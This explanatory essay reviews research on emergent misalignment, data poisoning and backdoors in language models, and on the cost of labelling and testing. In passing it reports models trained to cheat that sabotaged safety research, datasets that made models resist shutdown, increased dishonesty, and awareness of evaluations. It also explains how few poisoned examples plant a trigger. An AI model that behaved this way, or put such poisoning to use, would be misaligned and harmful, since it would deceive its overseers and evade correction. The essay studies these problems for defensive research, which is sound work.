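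Researchers have found traces of such characters inside models. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into features, or recurring patterns, and looked for those that grew stronger in the misaligned versions. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models and searched a million web documents for the source of the features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that fine-tuning brings out characters the model had already learned.

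The theory is less helpful when several characters fit the training data. Someone who gives terrible advice might be malicious or joking. Wang's team found that obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm and led to more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice strengthened a feature for understatement. A developer might not have predicted this, and it is easy to name a character that fits once the result is known. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers.

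### More examples and stronger models

Schreiber and Goldstein studied when misalignment appears during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, with two runs per model, and compared copies saved during training with copies trained on secure code. Seven runs ended in misalignment. The table shows how far each of the seven had progressed at the last test before misalignment appeared.

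| Model | Parameters | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 671 billion | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 671 billion | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 235 billion | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 235 billion | 1,536 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3,584 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 30 billion | 4,096 | 100% |
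| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained only | 671 billion | 4,608 | 99% |

In most runs the model had nearly mastered the task before it became misaligned, so a developer could have stopped training in time. Stopping early didn't work for reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the questions about harm. Models trained on that advice became misaligned after learning 39 percent of the task on average, and none could learn 90 percent of it without becoming misaligned. Stopping early would also be harder with a learner that needed only ten examples, since the interval between learning the task and becoming misaligned might last only one or two examples.

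The number of examples needed to cause broad misalignment seems to depend on how much each one reveals about character. When Wang's team mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was bad, compared with three quarters of the code. Two examples of reckless financial advice in a prompt were enough to change Gemini's answers to unrelated questions.

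In his interview, Evans says that researchers don't understand well how a model's strength relates to its vulnerability, that bigger models don't seem to avoid the problem, and that they can do more damage once misaligned. His example is a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks when Anthropic trained it in a realistic setting. When researchers then used it for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. The published summary of the interview goes further than Evans does and states that stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones.

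Some measurements support the stronger claim. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 across GPT-4o and the 12 open models between a model's size and how misaligned it became after training on insecure code. For medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. Only two open models became misaligned in both runs on code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues (2025) found a misalignment rate of about 42 percent in Qwen3-32B after medical training and at most 9 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version.

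However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found no clear relationship with size. Qwen3-8B was slightly more susceptible than Qwen3-32B, and the two newest models were the least susceptible, with one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changing. Most of these models were far smaller than the ones behind Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, so both results could be right. Size is also a poor measure of capability, because a new model can outperform a much larger old one. The evidence suggests that very large models of the 2024 and 2025 generations were more vulnerable than small ones, but it doesn't show that models become more vulnerable as they become more capable.

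### Attempts to forecast the result

The most direct way to test whether people can predict a dataset's effects is to show it to them and ask how a model trained on it will behave. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to build 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

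Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose one of eight possible effects for each. They were right 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent because many datasets had several of the effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time. Both scores are less impressive than they look because 67 percent of the datasets made models resist shutdown. Choosing that effect every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the effect the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing.

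These datasets are harder than most because the search selected them for being surprising. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when Ye's team repeated the training. But 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, so a developer could learn something about a large model by first training a small one on the same data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations before fine-tuning to forecast which prompts will get malicious answers afterwards. The researchers measured how close the activations for 822 test prompts were to those for the training data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect forecast. This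 probably overstates how well the method works for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged malice over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best-performing layer.

Distance also failed to predict how the answers would change when the researchers reworded a question or added random characters to it. A more elaborate measure did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But it requires the fine-tuned model's answers to other prompts, so it can't be used before training.

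The same limit applies to the forecasts that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026. They recorded a model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. To do this, they fitted a formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and applied it to the rest. The forecasts explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation between questions. Because the method needs scores from the fine-tuned model, a developer could use it to choose further questions to ask a model that has already been trained, but not to decide whether to train it.

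*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* comes closer to a forecast. The researchers trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed. They then tried to predict these changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it acted on the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the maximum possible for this kind of method was about 0.89.

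A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. But the descriptions' failure to predict which values will change together is just as important, because developers usually discuss values in words. For example, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories, according to a study the paper cites. The pattern of similarities was much the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the method may improve as researchers map more values.

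Li and colleagues think their results refute the persona explanation. When they instructed models to be evil, the models' malice showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, although the content was the same. These findings count against the idea that the model switches completely to one evil character. They are easier to reconcile with the persona selection model, in which training shifts the odds between characters and the context of a question can shift them again. Asking about character may help predict the kind of change, and distance helps predict where it will be strongest.

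### Larger surprises, but fewer places to hide

Broad generalisation makes a mistaken lesson more harmful, since a model trained on bad advice about cars can give bad advice about money too. It also makes the mistake easier to find. If a model gives malicious answers to 6 percent of ordinary questions, 49 random questions have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. If it misbehaves in only 1 percent of situations, the same chance requires 299 random tests. A model that had learned only to write insecure code would pass any number of tests on other subjects.

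Misalignment can also be detected from a model's internal activations. The feature that Wang's team linked to questionable characters distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones. It became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which their tests found no misaligned answers. Training GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misalignment, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well.

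But conduct after narrow training is only partly coherent. Of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found either misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, only five showed both, so a developer who tested for one could miss the other. Repair may also be incomplete. Evans's team trained a model mostly on normal recipes, with poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes. The model gave sensible advice about making money, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A tester who had seen the recipes might have thought to ask about cooking fish, but probably not about careers at sea.

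Evans expects the effects of narrow good examples to spread in the same way as those of bad ones, but notes that almost any kind of misalignment is harmful, whereas developers want one particular kind of good character and need it to be extremely reliable. With a billion users, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misconduct would affect many people. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic has already traced increased dishonesty in the commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 to a training dataset about business skills.

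## Poisoning experiments: how many bad examples it takes

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models on data that was bad throughout. Real training data is more likely to contain many good examples and a few bad ones that an attacker planted or a developer missed. Several teams have measured how few bad examples it takes to change a model. Their results are the closest evidence available on whether a system that learned from few good examples would also learn from few bad ones.

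### The 250-document study

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what the Chinchilla work recommends, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger, which is a simple kind of backdoor.

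At every model size, poisoning succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it is also more sample-efficient, so it learns more from each poisoned document. If this explanation is right, the study is evidence that greater sample efficiency makes a model easier to poison.

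However, their own comparisons show little dilution to offset. Models of the same size responded about equally to the poison whether they had half or double the usual amount of clean text. In a separate test, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. Both results fit the earlier point that text without the trigger is no evidence against the backdoor.

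Without dilution, larger and more efficient models should have needed fewer poisoned documents, and perhaps they did. The study tested only three quantities, so the number needed could have fallen from 240 in the smallest model to 110 in the largest without changing the results.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. According to the formula they fitted to the results, making the dataset a hundred times larger adds only three or four to the number of bad examples needed.

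They also changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest learning rate, GPT-3.5 needed 90 poisoned examples for the German backdoor to work more than 80 percent of the time, but at a rate 16 times as high it needed only 20 examples. This is the closest anyone has come to varying the speed of learning directly. But a higher learning rate isn't the same as greater sample efficiency, because it makes every example move the model further whether or not the model ends up performing better.

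The study has clear limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and the largest model was about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.1. The German backdoor also faded slowly under further clean training, and training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers took GPT-3.5 models poisoned with 90 or 180 examples and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of these new examples greatly weakened the backdoor. Weakening it therefore took about as many examples as creating it, though the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

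### Are larger models easier to poison?

A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), held the training text fixed and changed only the model's size. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They counted the backdoor as successful on a test prompt if it appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. In one version, the backdoor succeeded on 13 percent of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent in the one with 1.7 billion and 93 percent in the one with 4 billion. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones.

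This backdoor also needed far more than 250 documents. In another version, the largest model's rate was 20 percent with about 500,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. The number needed therefore varies, and a more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training may require much more poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through that training. If so, their result partly reflects how well a model retains what it learns, as well as how quickly it learns.

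Earlier fine-tuning studies also found that larger models were generally more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that, after training with the same 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were bad. Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour and political bias from the same data. The trend for a backdoor in computer code was similar but could have been due to chance. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, the larger models were less vulnerable.

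Bowen and colleagues offer sample efficiency as one possible explanation. Another is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. They suggest testing whether larger models also learn harmless behaviour faster. If the larger models' advantage is the same as for harmful behaviour, general sample efficiency is the more likely explanation.

Tests on newer models give mixed results on the effect of size. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), the average success rate of three attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder models rose from 78.6 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2 percent at 14 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no consistent trend between 1 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B was the model most susceptible to a backdoor that switched off refusals, but it resisted a misclassification backdoor that worked well on the other models. A model's training and the behaviour being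 taught may matter as much as its size. Size is also a poor proxy for sample efficiency, because larger models usually also have more knowledge and memorise more.

### Gradual damage and sudden jumps

Poison can lower a model's general quality gradually. Halder and colleagues corrupted increasing shares of the training tokens, ε, and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by roughly C·ε^a, a formula with no threshold below which poison is harmless. Both C and a rose with model size, so the damage to larger models shrank faster as the corrupted share fell.

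Specific behaviours can appear much more suddenly. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, trained one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on those lists. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. After 250 lists, the second copy agreed with false statements about 94 percent of the time, an increase of more than 50 percentage points. Using more lists, up to 8,000, changed the rate little. Other qualities, such as truthfulness, declined more gradually, mostly after 500 lists. This was a small proof of concept on an old model that measured behaviour with an automatic similarity score.

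In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a threshold in a larger set of 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples produced a backdoor, and backdoors became common only at about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with backdoor success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent, although their training losses were almost identical.

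The Bayesian account of learning from prompts also allows for such jumps. A threshold makes behaviour harder to predict. A developer who tests a model trained on half the poison may see no effect, and one who repeats the full training run may get a clean model once and a corrupted one the next time.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean examples strengthened poison instead of weakening it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the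 mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture required still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 percent.

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In one version, the researchers paired requests bearing Michael's name with outdated bird names, and requests bearing other names with current ones. In earlier work, training on the outdated names had given a model a nineteenth-century persona. In another version, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch and the wrong label.

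| Experiment | Bad examples | Clean examples added | Effect of the trigger without them | Effect of the trigger with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8% | 72% |
| Misread digits | 500 | 9,000 | 10% | 61% |

In another experiment, the bad examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks after an instruction that asked it to. Developers sometimes add such an instruction during training so that the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. In this experiment, the instruction became a trigger for bad behaviour elsewhere. When it was present, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if all 970 examples were bad, and 15.7 percent were misaligned if only a fifth were bad and the rest were clean.

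### How contrast gives the trigger its meaning

The restaurant example can show how this happens. Suppose a new waiter works only Friday dinners, where a colleague teaches him to hurry the guests. The lesson might apply to dinners or to Fridays. Dinner is more noticeable, so he connects hurrying with dinner and behaves normally when he first serves a Friday breakfast. Now suppose he also works dinners on other days, when nobody hurries the guests. Those dinners set a good example, but they also show him that the reason for hurrying is Friday rather than dinner, so he hurries the Friday breakfast guests too.

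In the German experiment, continuing a list of numbers corresponds to dinner and the name Michael to Friday. Clarke and colleagues describe the process with a regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they are of the same kind. The constants a and c set how slowly the learner changes. It behaves as if it had already seen some ordinary examples, a of the task alone and c of the trigger alone. The task is much more prominent than the trigger, which is a name, so a is much smaller than c.

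With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent after adding 100,000 clean ones with q = 1. Adding unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves the figure at 3 percent. The kind of clean data also mattered in the experiments, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German. The formula doesn't explain every result, since Google's Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language experiments used only two small models and poison that the researchers had constructed, so nobody knows how common the effect is in ordinary training.

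A developer who buys a dataset might check it by training a small model on it, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with other data. In the German experiment, this check would have found nothing, and the mixing would have created the backdoor. Filters that judge examples one at a time have a similar weakness. *TraceGuard* (2026), which concerns image-text pairs, points out that poison works through the combined effect of many samples, while existing filters judge each sample separately. Developers therefore need to test the mixture they will use.

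Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, because a feature that appears mainly on bad examples can become a trigger. They haven't tested this, and it would conflict with another safeguard, teaching the model which sources to trust, which requires some mark of origin.

### Fewer bad examples, but less data to check

These experiments support the forecast that a more sample-efficient learner would take fewer bad examples to poison. They also support the opposing forecast that developers could train such a learner on so little data that they could inspect all of it.

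Suppose 250 bad examples are needed to corrupt an ordinary learner and five to corrupt an efficient one. A hurried checker who notices each bad example 10 percent of the time is almost certain to find at least one of the 250, and can then investigate its source. The same checker has only a 41 percent chance of finding any of the five. But a small dataset leaves time for careful checking, and a checker who notices each bad example 90 percent of the time has a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five.

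So the second forecast is stronger when the dataset is small and the bad examples look bad, but it fails when they look harmless. Even a careful reader of the number lists in the German experiment would find no German in them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that inspect or filter the data, and its tests included defenders who knew the attack's method and target. The first forecast is stronger if developers give an efficient learner trillions of tokens, because five bad documents might then be enough and nobody could read the whole dataset to find them.

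Clarke's formula gives a rough idea of how sample efficiency could affect poisoning. If a more efficient learner has values of a and c that are both a hundred times smaller, then 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones affect it as much as 5,000 among 100,000 affect the original learner. Because the poisoned share is the same in both cases, the learner's efficiency greatly helps an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of examples, but not one who can corrupt a fixed share of the data.

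### An experiment that would vary only efficiency

No experiment has yet varied sample efficiency alone. Changing model size or learning rate also changes other things. A better test would compare two models with the same number of parameters and the same scores on ordinary tasks, one of them trained with a method that needed fewer examples to reach those scores. Existing methods, such as first training a model on synthetic grid patterns, could produce a modest difference in sample efficiency.

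Researchers would count how many examples each model needed to learn a harmless habit, how many poisoned ones it needed to acquire a harmless backdoor, and how many corrections it took to remove the backdoor. They would need to test closely spaced numbers of examples, rather than jumping from 100 to 250 documents, and repeat each test with several random seeds. They should train both models on datasets of equal size, and also on datasets scaled to what each model needs. People who didn't know where the poison was should try to find it.

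Suppose the ordinary model acquires the backdoor from 250 bad examples, and the efficient one needs a tenth as much data for ordinary tasks. The results could then be read as follows:

| Bad examples the efficient model needs | Poisoned share, if its dataset is a tenth the size | What this would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | Ten times the ordinary model's | Efficiency on good examples doesn't carry over to bad ones |
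| 25 | The same | It learns good and bad lessons faster by the same factor |
| 5 | A fifth of the ordinary model's | It is more fragile even relative to the data it needs |

The number of examples needed to correct a model would matter as much as the number needed to corrupt it. If both numbers fell at the same rate, developers could repair a corrupted model with few examples once they noticed the problem. If correction still took 250 examples when five could corrupt a model, undoing a small mistake could take fifty times as many examples as making it. Researchers should also train each model on the poison both alone and mixed with clean data, because a test on the poison alone would have missed the German backdoor.

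## How much human feedback and checking a faster learner would need

The number of examples a system needs largely determines how much work people must do to teach it, but people also have to check what it learned. For example, a manager might train a waiter who learns quickly in one evening and still have to watch him for months to find out how often he makes mistakes.

### More care over each lesson

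A developer who needs fewer labels (human judgements about what a system should do) can spend more on each one. A budget of $1 million buys 100,000 labels at $10 or 500 at $2,000. If labellers earn $100 an hour, $10 pays for six minutes, which is enough to read two answers and pick the better one. For $2,000, four experts could each study a case for four hours and then discuss it for another hour.

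More care should mean fewer random errors. A source that is right a fraction r of the time multiplies the odds of whatever it favours by r/(1 − r). Since it also favours the wrong answer a fraction 1 − r of the time, the average evidence from one label, measured in log odds, is

(2r − 1)·ln(r/(1 − r))

The evidence per label is 2.65 for a careful label that is right 95 percent of the time, 0.83 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.08 at 60 percent. One careful label therefore carries as much evidence as about three labels at 80 percent accuracy or 33 at 60 percent. But the money that buys 500 careful labels would buy 100,000 at 60 percent accuracy, and about 16,000 of those would provide the same evidence. A learner that needs a lot of evidence does better with cheap labels, so developers can afford careful ones only if the learner is efficient.

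Labeling each case carefully matters more when the cheap labels are all wrong in the same way, like the manager's mistaken scolding, because buying more of them only reinforces the error. Someone with 20 hours for each case could ask the parents.

A thought experiment from an online discussion takes this argument to an extreme. An AI company has a digital copy of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at age five, runs it at ten times normal speed, and has to raise him to be an adult who does what the company intends. With 100 teachers, he would get ten hours of teachers' time for every hour he experienced, and he would reach 18 in about 16 months. The company could probably teach him well for some years of his life. But the real von Neumann went on to work on the atomic bomb, and if the copy gave advice on such a project, his teachers might be unable to tell whether he had deliberately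 made it subtly wrong. Hiring more teachers would help only if some of them could judge the advice.

In this story, the company's copy of a child's brain would also come with a child's social drives, which Byrnes thinks good values require. AI developers may lack this advantage.

### Savings that researchers have measured

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the program's reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the programs did.

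The researchers also found that the timing of the feedback mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The early comparisons hadn't covered the situations the program later reached. People therefore had to keep comparing its behaviour as it improved, even though they made few comparisons overall.

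Google researchers reported a larger saving in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025). They wanted models to recognise advertisements that break content rules, such as clickbait. A model labelled a large pool of advertisements, and the researchers looked for pairs that were nearly alike but had received different labels. They sent these pairs to experts, retrained the model on their labels and repeated the process. Fewer than 500 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowd workers, and the model's agreement with experts improved by up to 65 percent. The experiment changed both who labelled the examples and how the researchers chose them, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

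Other teams have saved labels mainly by choosing what to ask people about. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every comparison in two public datasets, then asked people to correct the labels that looked most doubtful. They matched the results of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that updates a model as each label arrives and asks about answers where its prediction of people's preferences is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels, which is far beyond anything they tested.

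Asking for human feedback on the cases where the model is most uncertain would probably help a more efficient learner too, though perhaps by a smaller factor, since a learner with a good prior has fewer open questions. But this approach misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. On some tasks in Christiano et al.'s experiments, choosing comparisons by uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random.

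Giving a model reasons as well as examples can further reduce the number of examples it needs. With all these methods, developers could plausibly use a few hundred well-chosen judgements to teach a very efficient learner how to behave.

### Why checking stays expensive

A learner that needs fewer examples may still need as much checking. In the PAC bound from learning theory, a learner needs (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where |H| is the number of possible rules, ε is the failure rate to rule out, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A better prior reduces only ln|H|. If the prior left a single candidate, ln|H| would be zero and the learner would need no examples, but confirming that the candidate was right would still take ln(1/δ)/ε random trials without a failure.

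For 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/ε trials without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 trials, or about 474,000 if one of them fails. These numbers don't depend on how many examples the system learned from.

At two minutes and $10 each, 300,000 trials would take one person five working years and cost $3 million. If an ordinary learner needs 100,000 labels at the same price and an efficient one needs 500, the cost of teaching falls from $1 million to $5,000. But the combined cost of teaching and trials falls by only about a quarter, from $4 million to just over $3 million.

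A low-stakes system may not need such a demanding test, but at a failure rate of one in 100,000, a popular chatbot would still fail 10,000 times in a billion conversations. The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need twice as many trials.

It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence about whether the model knows when it is being evaluated. A more efficient learner could make this awareness a bigger problem, since it might need fewer clues to recognise a test.

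### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

Random trials are a poor way to check rare but important cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) instead proposes testing many requirements separately, in a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement specifies a kind of situation, a measure of how badly the system does in it, and the worst acceptable score. For the waiter, one requirement might cover greetings at ordinary tables and another bills for families with tired toddlers. The manager tests the second only with such families, so good service at 99 other tables can't hide a failure at theirs.

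Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of two self-driving systems that learn by imitating people. One predicts human steering more accurately on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards worse. It is far more dangerous, yet its average score is better because hazards are rare. A separate requirement for how well a system handles hazards would reveal the problem.

The developer trains the system on some requirements and checks it on others drawn at random from the same pool. The aim is to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole pool than on the requirements it trained on. To get within ε of the true gap with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the simplest test needs

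8·ln(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples of each. It also needs the same number of new examples of the training requirements, for comparison. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 examples. The formula holds however the system was trained and contains nothing about how efficiently it learns.

Even this test is coarse. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap uses the square of each shortfall from a threshold. A system that met every training requirement but missed every threshold in the wider pool by 0.3 would have a gap of 0.09, which is smaller than the margin of error, ε. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. With a more elaborate test that assesses most requirements roughly and a few precisely, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no test can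 improve on that rate in the worst case.

Developers can do much better if they only want a pass or a fail. In this version, the system must pass every requirement in the sample, and the number needed is

2·ln(1/δ)/ε

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a system seriously violates fewer than 1 percent of the requirements, where "seriously" means missing the threshold by more than 0.1. With δ = 0.05, this takes 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 21,000 examples. A system that seriously violated more than 1 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The developer needs twice as many requirements as the rule of three gives, because a short test of one requirement may catch a serious violation only half the time.

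Both tests apply to one fixed system. If developers retrain it because of the results, they need fresh requirements to test it again. A system that keeps learning after release would need repeated checks.

Sample efficiency could still reduce how many requirements a system must train on before it satisfies the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many that would be, but a related result suggests that the number depends on the prior. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that sees several answers to each question, is told which ones are acceptable, and must then pick acceptable answers to new questions. They define the "alignment dimension" as the largest number of pairs of answers for which every combination of verdicts is possible under the rules the learner considers. If this number is infinite, no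 finite amount of feedback is guaranteed to be enough. A prior under which a few verdicts settle many others makes the problem learnable.

All the guarantees in Aligned-PAC learning depend on the pool of requirements. Thousands of nearly identical requirements could miss an important part of what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that it might share the learner's blind spots.

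### Whether better labels are available

The case for spending more on each label depends on the extra money buying better judgement. An experiment with AI safety researchers suggests that better judgement is hard to buy when no measurement can settle the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark to test whether models can judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

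When the researchers worked alone, one person's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other discussion pair only 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. After the discussions, agreement was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to preferences that researchers said they were strongly confident in after discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final benchmark, they also required the two scores to differ by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77 percent of the time.

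Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping hard questions. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but developers can't drop the hard questions about how a system should behave. In transcripts of the discussions, about 17 percent of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9 percent because somebody didn't know of earlier work. More time could fix these. Twenty hours of study might not settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21 percent that came from different views about what makes a proposal valuable.

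The labels already took a lot of expert time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. This came to 90 hours for the whole project, or about an hour for each of the 92 pairs. But the researchers had only ten minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. If that is right, the experiment underestimates what careful experts can do, and nobody has repeated it with a day per proposal.

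Google's researchers found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement was above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a choice between two equally likely options, that means agreeing 90 percent of the time. The 77 percent in TASTE corresponds to 0.54, and the researchers' first attempts correspond to 0.06. The threshold may differ for other tasks, but it suggests that a method that works for clickbait might fail for questions on which experts disagree.

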